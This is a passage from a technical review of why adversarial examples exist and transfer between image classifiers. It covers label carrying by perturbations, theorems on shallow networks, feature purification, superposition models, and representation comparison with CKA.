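The last row illustrates the third theorem, which is about the angle between a linear classifier's gradient (its weight vector) and the line between the class centres. Adversarial training reduces the largest angle that any position of the centres can produce, from 79° to 53° with the variances above. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. The theorem covers only this worst case, and they note that in more than two dimensions adversarial training does not always improve the alignment.

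In this model, attacks transfer automatically between two classifiers trained on separate samples, because both estimate the same mean and covariance and end up with weights near (1, 30). But as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifiers receive the same coordinates instead of computing features from pixels.

### Label carrying in a linear classifier

A linear classifier is also simple enough to show how perturbations teach a new learner. Suppose the source has weights $w$, and write $u=w/\|w\|$ for the same direction with length 1. The strongest ℓ2 attack towards a new label $t=\pm1$ moves every image along $u$:

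$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,t\,u .$$

The simplest linear learner sets its weights to the average of label times image. If the new labels are random, they are unrelated to the original images, so $\mathbb E[t\,x]=0$. Since $t^2=1$, this leaves

$$\mathbb E[t\,x']=\mathbb E[t\,x]+\varepsilon\,u\,\mathbb E[t^2]=\varepsilon\,u .$$

The new learner recovers the source's weights exactly, apart from their scale, and gives the same answers.

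The perturbation can be far smaller than the image because it always has the same relation to the label, while the image content averages out. If the pixel values of CIFAR-10-sized images have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a typical image is at an $L_2$ distance of about 14 from the mean image, which is 28 times the usual perturbation budget of 0.5. But over 50,000 images with random labels, the average of $t\,x$ shrinks to about $14/\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx0.06$, an eighth of the perturbation's size.

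The new learner's accuracy on ordinary images depends on the source. The new learner's average score for class $+1$ is $\varepsilon\,u^\top\mu_*$, which is positive only if the source's weights point towards the right class. If the source had relied on a coordinate unrelated to the classes, the new learner would recover that weight just as well but perform at chance on ordinary images.

This bears on the dispute between Wallace and Engstrom and colleagues. In the linear case, copying the source model is the same as learning the feature it uses. High accuracy on ordinary images shows that the copied direction is useful there, but the new learner learned it from the attack on the source. The original images contribute nothing to the result, so perturbed noise would teach the learner equally well.

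### Shifted labels

With only two classes, shifting the labels means swapping them, so $t=-y$. The image content no longer averages out:

$$\mathbb E[t\,x']=-\mu_*+\varepsilon\,u .$$

The first term pushes the learner toward the wrong classes, and the second pushes it toward the right ones. For the simplest learner, the first term outweighs the second whenever the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\|\mu_*\|$, the distance from the origin to a class centre. The learner then relies on the visible class.

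A learner that also takes account of how the data vary can reach the opposite conclusion. Least squares, which fits the labels as closely as a linear function can, gives weights proportional to $\Sigma_*^{-1}(-\mu_*+\varepsilon u)$. If the source has the weights from standard training, $w=\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*$, the new learner's average score for ordinary images of class $+1$ is proportional to

$$-\,\mu_*^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*+\varepsilon\,\|w\| .$$

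This is positive exactly when the attack is strong enough to reverse the source's average score. In the example with weights (1, 30), that takes a budget of $10/30=0.33$. At a budget of 0.6, the two learners have the following accuracies on ordinary data, given unlimited training examples.

| New learner | Random labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average of label times image | 99.9% | 18% |
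| Least squares | 80% | 99.4% |

With swapped labels, the first coordinate still indicates the old class, but the attack has reversed the second. Least squares, like the source model, puts most of its weight on the second coordinate because it varies less. With random labels, the original class content is noise because it is unrelated to the new label. Least squares cancels part of this noise by giving the first coordinate a negative weight, which lowers accuracy on ordinary data.

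Real networks did better with random labels than with shifted ones, so the second row can't be used to predict results on CIFAR-10. The example still shows that a perturbed training set doesn't by itself determine what a new classifier learns. This may help explain why some networks in the shifted-label experiments relied on the fragile patterns and others relied on the visible class.

### Extension to neural networks

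*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved a version of the linear argument for a network with one hidden layer. The network uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. Its last layer is fixed, and training continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps. The theorems also require the training images to be almost perpendicular to one another.

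Under these conditions, an earlier result by Frei and colleagues says that the trained network has a linear decision boundary. Its answer for an image $z$ is the sign of

$$f_{\text{source}}(z)=\sum_n\lambda_n\,y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle .$$

Each training image $x_n$ contributes its label $y_n$ to the classification of an image $z$, scaled by an amount that depends on the inner product of $x_n$ and $z$ (a measure of how much the two images overlap) and on a positive weight $\lambda_n$. The strongest attack on the resulting decision boundary moves an image along $q=\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$. The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training images, each signed by its label, even though it looks like noise.

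If a new network of the same kind trains on the perturbed images with new labels $t_n$, its answer is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f_{\text{source}}(z)}{\|q\|} ,$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's weights for the training images. As in the linear case, one term comes from the mislabelled images and the other from the perturbations, and the latter has the same sign as the source's answer.

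With random labels, the contributions of the mislabelled images largely cancel. Given $N$ training images of $d$ values each, and a test image that overlaps a little with every one of them, the mislabelled term is at most of order $d/N$, while the perturbation term is of order $d/\sqrt N$. Kumano and colleagues proved that in the limit of large $N$ and $d$, the two networks agree with at least 99.99% probability, except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. The proof also assumes that the contributions in the source network do not mostly cancel.

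With labels that follow a fixed rule, the two terms grow at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't determine which one is larger. To explain success with swapped labels, Kumano and colleagues also assume that standard networks rely only on the non-robust part of each image. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a similar result in a different model. On data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust features, a two-layer convolutional network given standard training learns mainly the non-robust ones. That result depends on how they built the data, so it doesn't establish the assumption for photographs.

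### Memorised noise and real images

Another theorem covers perturbations added to random noise instead of images. If there are enough noise images and each has enough values, the new network agrees with the source on any input with high probability. It also classifies all the source's training images correctly, though it was trained on none of them.

Kumano and colleagues tested this with artificial data. The source network was trained on 1,000 noise images, each with 10,000 values and a random label. They perturbed 10,000 fresh noise images, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.78, and trained a new network on them. The new network gave 99% of the original noise images their original labels, compared with 50% after training on unperturbed noise. With 100 values per image, the figure was 63%.

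No pattern links these images to their labels, so the perturbations must have carried what the source had memorised. Wallace's 32 random points gave a similar result, but an attack could reach a neighbouring point in that case, whereas two noise images here are typically about 80 apart, a hundred times the budget. The theorems therefore show that perturbations can pass on what a source has learned, whether or not it holds for new data. To explain how perturbations carry labels on photographs, one also needs the fact that the source is accurate on photographs it has not seen.

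The team also tried real images. They used a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. They drew each image's random label from the nine wrong classes. The "few pixels" attack could change 10 pixels by any amount on MNIST, 35 on Fashion-MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, where random guessing gives 10%.

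| Perturbation | Labels | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| ℓ2 | Shifted | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| ℓ∞ | Random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| ℓ∞ | Shifted | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Few pixels | Random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Few pixels | Shifted | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |
| ℓ2, on noise images | Random | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

The 42.8% for the CIFAR-10 shifted-label set is close to the original 43.7%, even though the network is different. The last row fits the theory less well. Noise images should be easier to learn from because they contain no misleading objects, but the new network learned nothing from them on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from photographs for the network to extract features that work on both.

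CIFAR-10 is far outside the theorems' conditions. For its 50,000 training images, the theorems require the overlap between any two to be less than 1/150,000 of their squared length. Images that close to perpendicular are linearly independent, so there can be at most as many of them as there are values in each image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The theorems also limit the budget to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, whereas budgets in practice are of the order of $\sqrt d$.

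### Wide networks and arbitrary data

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the condition that images be almost perpendicular, along with the limits on budget and training time. It instead requires a very wide hidden layer, with the number of units growing at least as fast as $d^2$. Each weight then barely moves during training, so almost every ReLU unit that starts active for a given image stays active. This makes the network's behaviour nearly linear in its weights and possible to calculate.

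For the simplest loss, a one-step attack on image $x_n$ moves it along a direction parallel to

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_k y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n ,$$

where $T$ is the source's training time and $\xi_n$ is a remainder. For ReLU units, $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is the probability that a unit with random starting weights is active for both images. The perturbation is again a signed sum of training images, but its direction now depends on the attacked image, because similar images count for more. The main term can grow in proportion to $T\sqrt d$ while the remainder stays roughly constant, so longer training and larger images bring the perturbation closer to the sum.

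The main theorems use one formula to approximate the source network and another to approximate the new network. With high probability, the two networks classify an input $z$ the same way if $z$ is far enough from both formulas' decision boundaries and both formulas assign $z$ the same class.

That agreement condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorems hold for any data distribution, but how many inputs satisfy the condition depends on the data. Kumano and colleagues show that an input satisfies the condition if its overlaps with the training images point consistently towards one class, but may not if they are evenly mixed.

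One experiment tested the theory on two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, with means of ±0.3 and a variance of 1 in every coordinate. The new network was trained on the perturbations alone. Its agreement with the source network improved with the number of dimensions, and about 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the proof requires.

In these data every direction has the same variance, which is the least vulnerable case by the first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues. Each class centre is 3 from the origin. The perturbations have length 0.01, far too small to reverse the difference between the classes, but they still carried labels. So when labels are random, perturbations can carry them without non-robust features, which agrees with Goh's finding that robust features leak into the random-target set. The earlier paper says that it does not consider whether the features in perturbations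 are robust.

Both sets of theorems also describe perturbations as sums of raw training images. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks respond to more abstract features, which their shallow networks cannot represent. The theorems do not address transfer between architectures, because the source network and the new network have the same architecture.

### A caution about Gaussian data

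Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, describes a case in which Gaussian data mislead. He used two clouds with means of $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ in every coordinate and trained a linear classifier adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget larger than $\mu$. The attacker can then push the average member of each class over to the other side, so the training data look almost entirely mislabelled. (The labels themselves stay correct, unlike in the label-carrying experiments.)

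The classifier learned the task anyway. In 100 dimensions it reached perfect accuracy on ordinary test data with budgets of up to four times $\mu$. To see why, consider one weight $\theta$, which should be positive. For the simplest loss and a learning rate $\eta$, an average training step changes it by

$$\eta(\mu-\varepsilon)\ \text{ if }\theta>0,\qquad \eta(\mu+\varepsilon)\ \text{ if }\theta<0 .$$

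When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\mu$, a positive weight drifts down in small steps, but as soon as it becomes negative, one large step makes it positive again. Hayes gives an example with $\varepsilon=1.5\mu$ in which the weight is positive in five steps out of six. Training that stops at an arbitrary point will therefore probably end with the correct sign. When $\varepsilon$ was ten times $\mu$, training ended with the correct sign less reliably, and with one loss function accuracy swung between 0% and 100% during training.

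A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not share this property. With ℓ∞ budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, its accuracy never rose above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Hayes concludes that results about robustness on simple data may not carry over to real images.

His comparison changes both the classifier and the data, so it doesn't show which of them matters. The attacks also differ in kind. The strongest attack on a linear classifier shifts all members of a class by the same amount, so the shape of each class's distribution doesn't change. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 127/255 is enough to turn every photograph into nearly the same uniform grey, leaving nothing to learn. Still, the warning applies to the Gaussian test of wide networks, which used the same kind of data. Kumano and colleagues partly address it by also testing pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but these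 images are much simpler than photographs.

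## Explanations from the way networks store features

The models described so far leave out most of what happens inside a deep network. Other researchers think part of the cause lies there, either in the weights of individual neurons or in the way a layer fits many features into limited space.

### Small mixtures in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that standard training can leave a small, fragile residue in each neuron's weights. In their data model, an image combines a few building blocks with noise $\xi$:

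$$x=\mathbf M z+\xi,\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w^*_j z_j\Big).$$

The columns $\mathbf M_j$ of the matrix $\mathbf M$ are $d$ perpendicular directions, one per feature. The number $z_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present, and only about $k$ of these numbers are non-zero in any image. Each feature counts for or against the label with a weight $w^*_j$, and the weights are similar in size.

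A network with one hidden layer learns this task almost perfectly. Many of its neurons then have weights close to

$$w_i\;\approx\;w^*_j\,\mathbf M_j\;+\;\frac kd\sum_{j'\neq j}w^*_{j'}\,\mathbf M_{j'} ,$$

up to scale and constant factors. The first term responds to one feature, as it should. The second is a "dense mixture", a trace of every other feature.

Suppose there are a million features, of which 144 are present in an image with a strength of 1/12 each, so that the image has length 1. Suppose also that the network has one neuron per feature, weights $w^*_j$ of ±1 and constant factors of 1. A typical image then produces an output of about 1, with the mixtures contributing only about 0.02. Shifting every feature by 0.00005 against the correct label changes the image by a length of 0.05 and moves the first terms by a total of 0.007. But each mixture adds up a million shifts, so together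 the 144 active neurons lower the output by about 1.04, enough to reverse the answer.

According to the theorem, standard training gives nearly 100% accuracy on ordinary data and nearly 0% under such attacks, even with unlimited training examples. The mixtures appear because each gradient step adds whatever correlates with the label at that moment, and the direction $\mathbf M w^*$, which combines all the features, always correlates with the label a little. Ordinary images contain too few features at once to expose the mixtures, so standard training does not remove them.

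Adversarial training removes these mixtures from the network's features. Starting from the standard weights, it changes them only slightly and reaches nearly 100% accuracy under attack. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification because the network keeps most of each feature it had learned and loses only the mixture.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute transfer to the direction $\mathbf M w^*$, which depends on the data and not on a network's random starting weights. One perturbation therefore fools every network that standard training produces in this setting. If all features have equal weight, this direction is also the difference between the average images of the two classes. Tramèr and colleagues fooled three kinds of model by moving images of digits along such a difference. The theorem covers only one architecture, though, and requires gradient descent and sparse features. Allen-Zhu and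 Li point out that on some other data, such as well-behaved Gaussian clouds, standard training already gives the best possible robustness.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same effect in deep networks on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they kept the early layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 and retrained the later layers in the standard way. Accuracy under attack fell to 0%, so robust early features did not protect the network. Adversarially training the same later layers raised it to over 42%, and most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. This agrees with the theory, although they stopped training once accuracy had recovered, partly because the weights might otherwise have drifted further.

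They also tried to rebuild perturbations from as few first-layer features of a robust network as possible. Perturbations computed on standard networks needed more features than those computed on robust ones, as one would expect if standard networks contain dense mixtures. Other causes could also make a perturbation look dense, so this result supports the account only indirectly.

### Fragile patterns tied to meaningful ones

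Springer and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are related to the objects people see. A network might respond to an artefact of the dataset that is unrelated to the object, or to a small part of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A tiny change can alter that texture while leaving the dog's shape intact. Springer and colleagues describe a feature like this texture as entangled with a robust one.

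To test for entanglement, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a nine-class version of ImageNet, using the random-target set and a version of the shifted-label set. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network. These images should contain only robust features, so if the non-robust features were unrelated artefacts, learning them would not help the networks classify the images. The column headings give the ℓ2 budget used to train the network behind the rebuilt images.

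| Training set | Ordinary images | Rebuilt, 1/16 | Rebuilt, 1/2 | Rebuilt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shifted labels | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, shifted labels | 38.3% | 23.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The random-target rows are weak evidence, because Goh's classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from leaked robust features alone. With shifted labels, robust features point to the wrong class and should push accuracy below chance, but it stayed above chance, by only one to four percentage points on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet margin is larger but less certain, because the nine classes differ greatly in size.

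The rebuilt images may also still contain non-robust features whose weights overlap with those of robust features, whether or not the two occur together in photographs. The test therefore supports a link between robust and non-robust features, but that link could be in the networks' weights rather than in the images.

Entanglement would explain why attacks transfer only sometimes. A dog has many small parts that predict "dog", and two networks may pick different ones. In line with this, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 1/16. At a budget of 1, the figure fell to 56.3%. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust features are more universal, so they use slightly robust networks as sources of attacks.

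### Three features in two dimensions

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, each feature has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that do this when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers and has to store three features, in the directions

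$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=(0,1),\qquad v_3=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(1,1).$$

If the features have strengths $x_1,x_2,x_3$, the layer contains $h=x_1v_1+x_2v_2+x_3v_3$. To read off feature 3, the next layer computes

$$v_3\cdot h=x_3+0.71\,x_1+0.71\,x_2 .$$

The last two terms are interference. An input with $x_1=x_2=0.1$ and without feature 3 gives $h=(0.1,\,0.1)$. An input that contains only feature 3 at a strength of 0.14 gives the same $h$, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

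An attacker can raise the reading of feature 3 the most by changing all three features at once. Adding 0.05 to each of the first two and 0.07 to the third is a change of length 0.1, and it raises the reading by 0.14. If the directions did not overlap, a change of that length could raise it by at most 0.1. The attacker's advantage grows as more features share the same number of dimensions. When $n$ directions of length 1 spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, a change of length $\varepsilon$ can raise a reading by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/m}$, which is more than twice $\varepsilon$ for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

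Ordinary inputs usually contain few features, so the interference is small and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove it. But an attacker can make many features slightly present at once, so that their combined interference is too large for the ReLU to remove. More data would not necessarily help, because superposition may be the best solution for sparse data even with unlimited examples.

### Experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18

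In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the models' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input norm. The paper does not estimate how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and the models became easier to attack. With one type of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

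The reverse experiment used adversarial training, which reduced the number of features per dimension. Models trained without it had about twice as much interference on average. However, some adversarially trained models were more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Models were also less vulnerable when they stored features in opposite pairs. Robustness therefore depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

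Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so for ImageNet Gorton and Lewis could only vary robustness and look for an effect on superposition. They compared ResNet-18s trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. (The layer widths they list belong to a ResNet-50, so it is unclear which network they measured.) They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

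That inference is weak because a robust network might ignore fine detail, which would make its activity easier to reconstruct even if its features overlapped just as much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that Gorton and Lewis did not test such alternatives, and it cites work by Bereska and colleagues in which the effective number of features sometimes rose with robustness.

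Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that attacks activate. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 features on average, a single-step attack 128, and a PGD attack 351. The interference explanation predicts the PGD result, but if the single-step attacks also fooled the network, an attack doesn't need to activate many extra features.

### How correlations in the data could make attacks transfer

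Two networks could arrange the same features differently, so overlap between features alone does not make attacks transfer. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that correlations between features might determine the arrangement, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

In their toy task, each class has its own inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network first compresses the inputs to $h=W_e x$, with fewer dimensions than classes, then scores class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. A change $\delta$ raises it by $(w_k-w_j)\cdot W_e\delta$, so the best change of length $\varepsilon$ is

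$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)\|_2}.$$

If each feature in the three-feature example stands for a class, the best change for an attack from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to $(-1,\,1,\,0)$, which leaves feature 3 unchanged. If another network stores feature 3 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ instead, its best change is proportional to $(-1,\,1,\,-1.41)$. Each network's best attack is then 71% as effective on the other network as that network's own best attack. If the second network had only rotated all three directions together, the overlaps and the best attacks would be the same in both networks.

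PGD found nearly the changes that the formula predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, and PGD follows the gradient that the formula describes.

In a more informative experiment, on correlations, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random weights on three versions of the task. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, inputs from two classes always occurred together. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together. The similarity column shows how similar the overlaps between class directions were in pairs of networks, for six classes in two dimensions.

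| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement | Attack transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Networks with the same design and the same kind of data can therefore have almost entirely different weaknesses, unless correlations in the data force them to arrange their features the same way. But as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, these networks receive the features as separate inputs instead of computing them from pixels.

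Stevinson and colleagues then gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted only if it changed the prediction without changing which class had the largest sum. With perpendicular directions, the network computed the correct rule, so any change to the input that altered its prediction also altered the correct answer.

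In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change its inputs. These controls show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples in this task, but not that it is necessary, and the researchers don't claim that it is. The two-Gaussian classifier is fragile even though it has only two coordinates and no features that share dimensions, and Allen-Zhu and Li's network is fragile even though its features are all perpendicular.

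### Tests on image classifiers

In experiments on real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They found the same trend in a ResNet-50 and in an MLP-Mixer, an architecture that uses neither convolution nor attention.

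Some of this correlation results from using only two dimensions. All ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so almost any change that favours the target class must move the other scores roughly as predicted.

Accuracy under attack fits the account less well. Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy against attacks of size 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, and conclude that a general lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. Based on the same figures, overlap in the last layer does not appear to be the main cause either. Earlier layers may still store features in superposition, but nobody knows the features there well enough to repeat the test.

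Standard training can also crowd the last layer even when that layer is not narrow. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that weight decay may create vulnerability, but this experiment measured the structure of the attacks, not how often they succeeded.

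Their explanation of transfer requires different networks to arrange the classes in similar ways. Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did so, for example by placing "cat" near "dog". Transformers trained first on millions of other images and then on CIFAR-10 made almost no errors on it, and their classes ended up about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If the last layer controls transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks. The researchers measured transfer only in the toy models, so this prediction is untested.

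### Rival or mechanism?

Gorton and Lewis present superposition as an alternative to non-robust features, while Stevinson and colleagues describe it as a complement to existing explanations. The two ideas partly address different questions, since non-robust features are patterns in images and superposition concerns how a network represents patterns. The same pattern could therefore be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other patterns the network represents in the same space.

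This makes Nakkiran's argument about twin features concrete. When other features interfere with a network's reading of a feature, the reading still matches the true feature on ordinary images, where few features are present, but departs from it when an attacker adds traces of many features. Dense mixtures have the same effect. In both cases, the images need not contain anything fragile. Attacks transfer if the data lead different networks to the same interference or mixture.

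Training on mislabelled adversarial images could help distinguish between the accounts. If images contain non-robust features, an attack adds real patterns of the target class, and any network able to detect them should learn from them. The same should happen under the entanglement account, in which the patterns are fragments of real objects. Gorton and Lewis attribute the result to attacks encoding interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test this.

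With random labels, superposition can produce the effect. In the first arrangement of the three features, the best attack towards each class adds some of that class's own feature and smaller amounts of the features that overlap with it. A simple learner that averages the perturbations for each label would classify all three features correctly when each occurs alone. Dense mixtures also contain information about the label, because the attack direction $\mathbf M w^*$ correlates with the true label. If noise and signal are equally large, classifying by that direction alone is right about 75% of the time.

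The shifted-label set is harder to explain by superposition. In the toy models, each feature is robust on its own, since a small change cannot turn an absent feature into a fully present one. An attacked image would therefore keep its original feature, which would always occur with the shifted label. A new network with room for every feature should learn this shifted rule and misclassify ordinary inputs, yet on CIFAR-10 the new network classified 43.7% of them correctly. Interference between robust features alone doesn't readily account for this result. The attacks must also have altered patterns in the images that predict the class and that a small change can reverse. Superposition could still influence which of these patterns a network relies on and how strongly it responds to them.

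## Comparisons of what independently trained networks learn

Attack transfer and label carrying are only indirect evidence that two networks have learned the same features. Researchers have also compared independently trained networks directly, and the results depend on whether they compare predictions on ordinary images, responses to changes in an image, or internal representations.

Two networks can agree on ordinary images without responding the same way to small changes or storing information the same way. In Nakkiran's argument, two features agree on every real image but respond in opposite ways to a tiny change. Even networks that respond identically to every possible image can store the information differently.

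### The same function in different coordinates

Suppose network A represents an image by the two numbers (3, 1) and subtracts the second from the first. The score is 2, and a positive score means "dog". Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it represents the image by (1, 3) and subtracts the first from the second. The two networks give the same score for every image.

An attacker changes the pixels until A's representation is (1.5, 2.5) and its score is −1. B's representation becomes (2.5, 1.5), and its score is also −1. The attacker could instead add (−1.5, 1.5) directly to A's representation, without changing the pixels, and the effect on A would be the same. Adding the same two numbers to B's representation gives (−0.5, 4.5) and a score of 5, so B classifies the image as a dog with more confidence than before.

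Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analyse the general case. The first network computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation and $w$ its final weights. The second has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$, so it computes the same function. Any change to the pixels then has exactly the same effect on both. A change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first network's score by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions, the strongest ℓ2 attack on the first representation keeps a fraction

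$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|_2^2},\qquad \mathbb E[R]=0,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac1H$$

of its effect on the second. Half the time $R$ is negative and the attack backfires. A ResNet-18's representation layer has 512 numbers, so the size of $R$ would average about 0.035, and the chance that it reaches 0.2 is below one in 10,000.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another, and added it either to the pixels or to a chosen layer's output, which is the network's internal representation of the image. The pixel attacks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not been optimised against. The representation attacks succeeded on the attacked networks but rarely on others, even when optimised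 against seven networks at once. Of the representation attacks, those on the first layer transferred best, possibly because early layers differ least between networks.

The smallest pixel budget in this test was 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is eight times the usual 8/255 and plainly visible, so the experiment isn't evidence about imperceptible patterns. The theory also assumes that both networks compute the same function on perturbed images, which an explanation of transfer has to establish. Nakkiran's attacks fool one ResNet-18 and almost no others, which shows that separately trained networks compute different functions close to nearly every image.

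Independently trained networks probably look different partly because their internal representations use different coordinates. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) cites several studies that connected parts of two networks through a simple transformation and lost little accuracy.

### Centred kernel alignment

A fair comparison of representations should therefore ignore the order of the units and any rotation. The most widely used measure that does so is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. They run the same $n$ images through both networks and record one layer of each in the matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean,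 they compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals $\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})$. The entries of $XX^{\top}$ are the dot products between the first network's representations of every pair of images, and $YY^{\top}$ holds the same for the second network. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between two tables that record which images each network treats as alike. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if someone rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales either representation.

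Stretching one direction of a representation more than another changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change can't distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are images. They also found that the directions of greatest variation are similar across random initialisations, so the scale of a direction carries information.

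Two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA below 1. For example, if a network has two uncorrelated units with variance 1, and a second network multiplies the first unit by 10 and divides the corresponding final weight by 10, the function is unchanged but the CKA between them is only 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a paper on when networks' representations must align, proves that even representations that are exactly aligned in its weaker sense need not have a high CKA, because scaling, duplicated units and redundant features all affect the score.

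The opposite error, scoring networks as similar when they compute different things, matters more for non-robust features. Suppose each network represents an image by two numbers. The first has variance 1 and is the same in both networks, while the second has variance 0.01 and is unrelated between them. Their CKA is 0.9999, but if the last layer multiplies the second number by 30, as the classifier in the two-Gaussian example does, that number mostly determines the answer. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports that CKA misses changes in all but the few directions that vary most. Fragile linear features lie along low-variance directions of the images, so CKA could easily overlook them.

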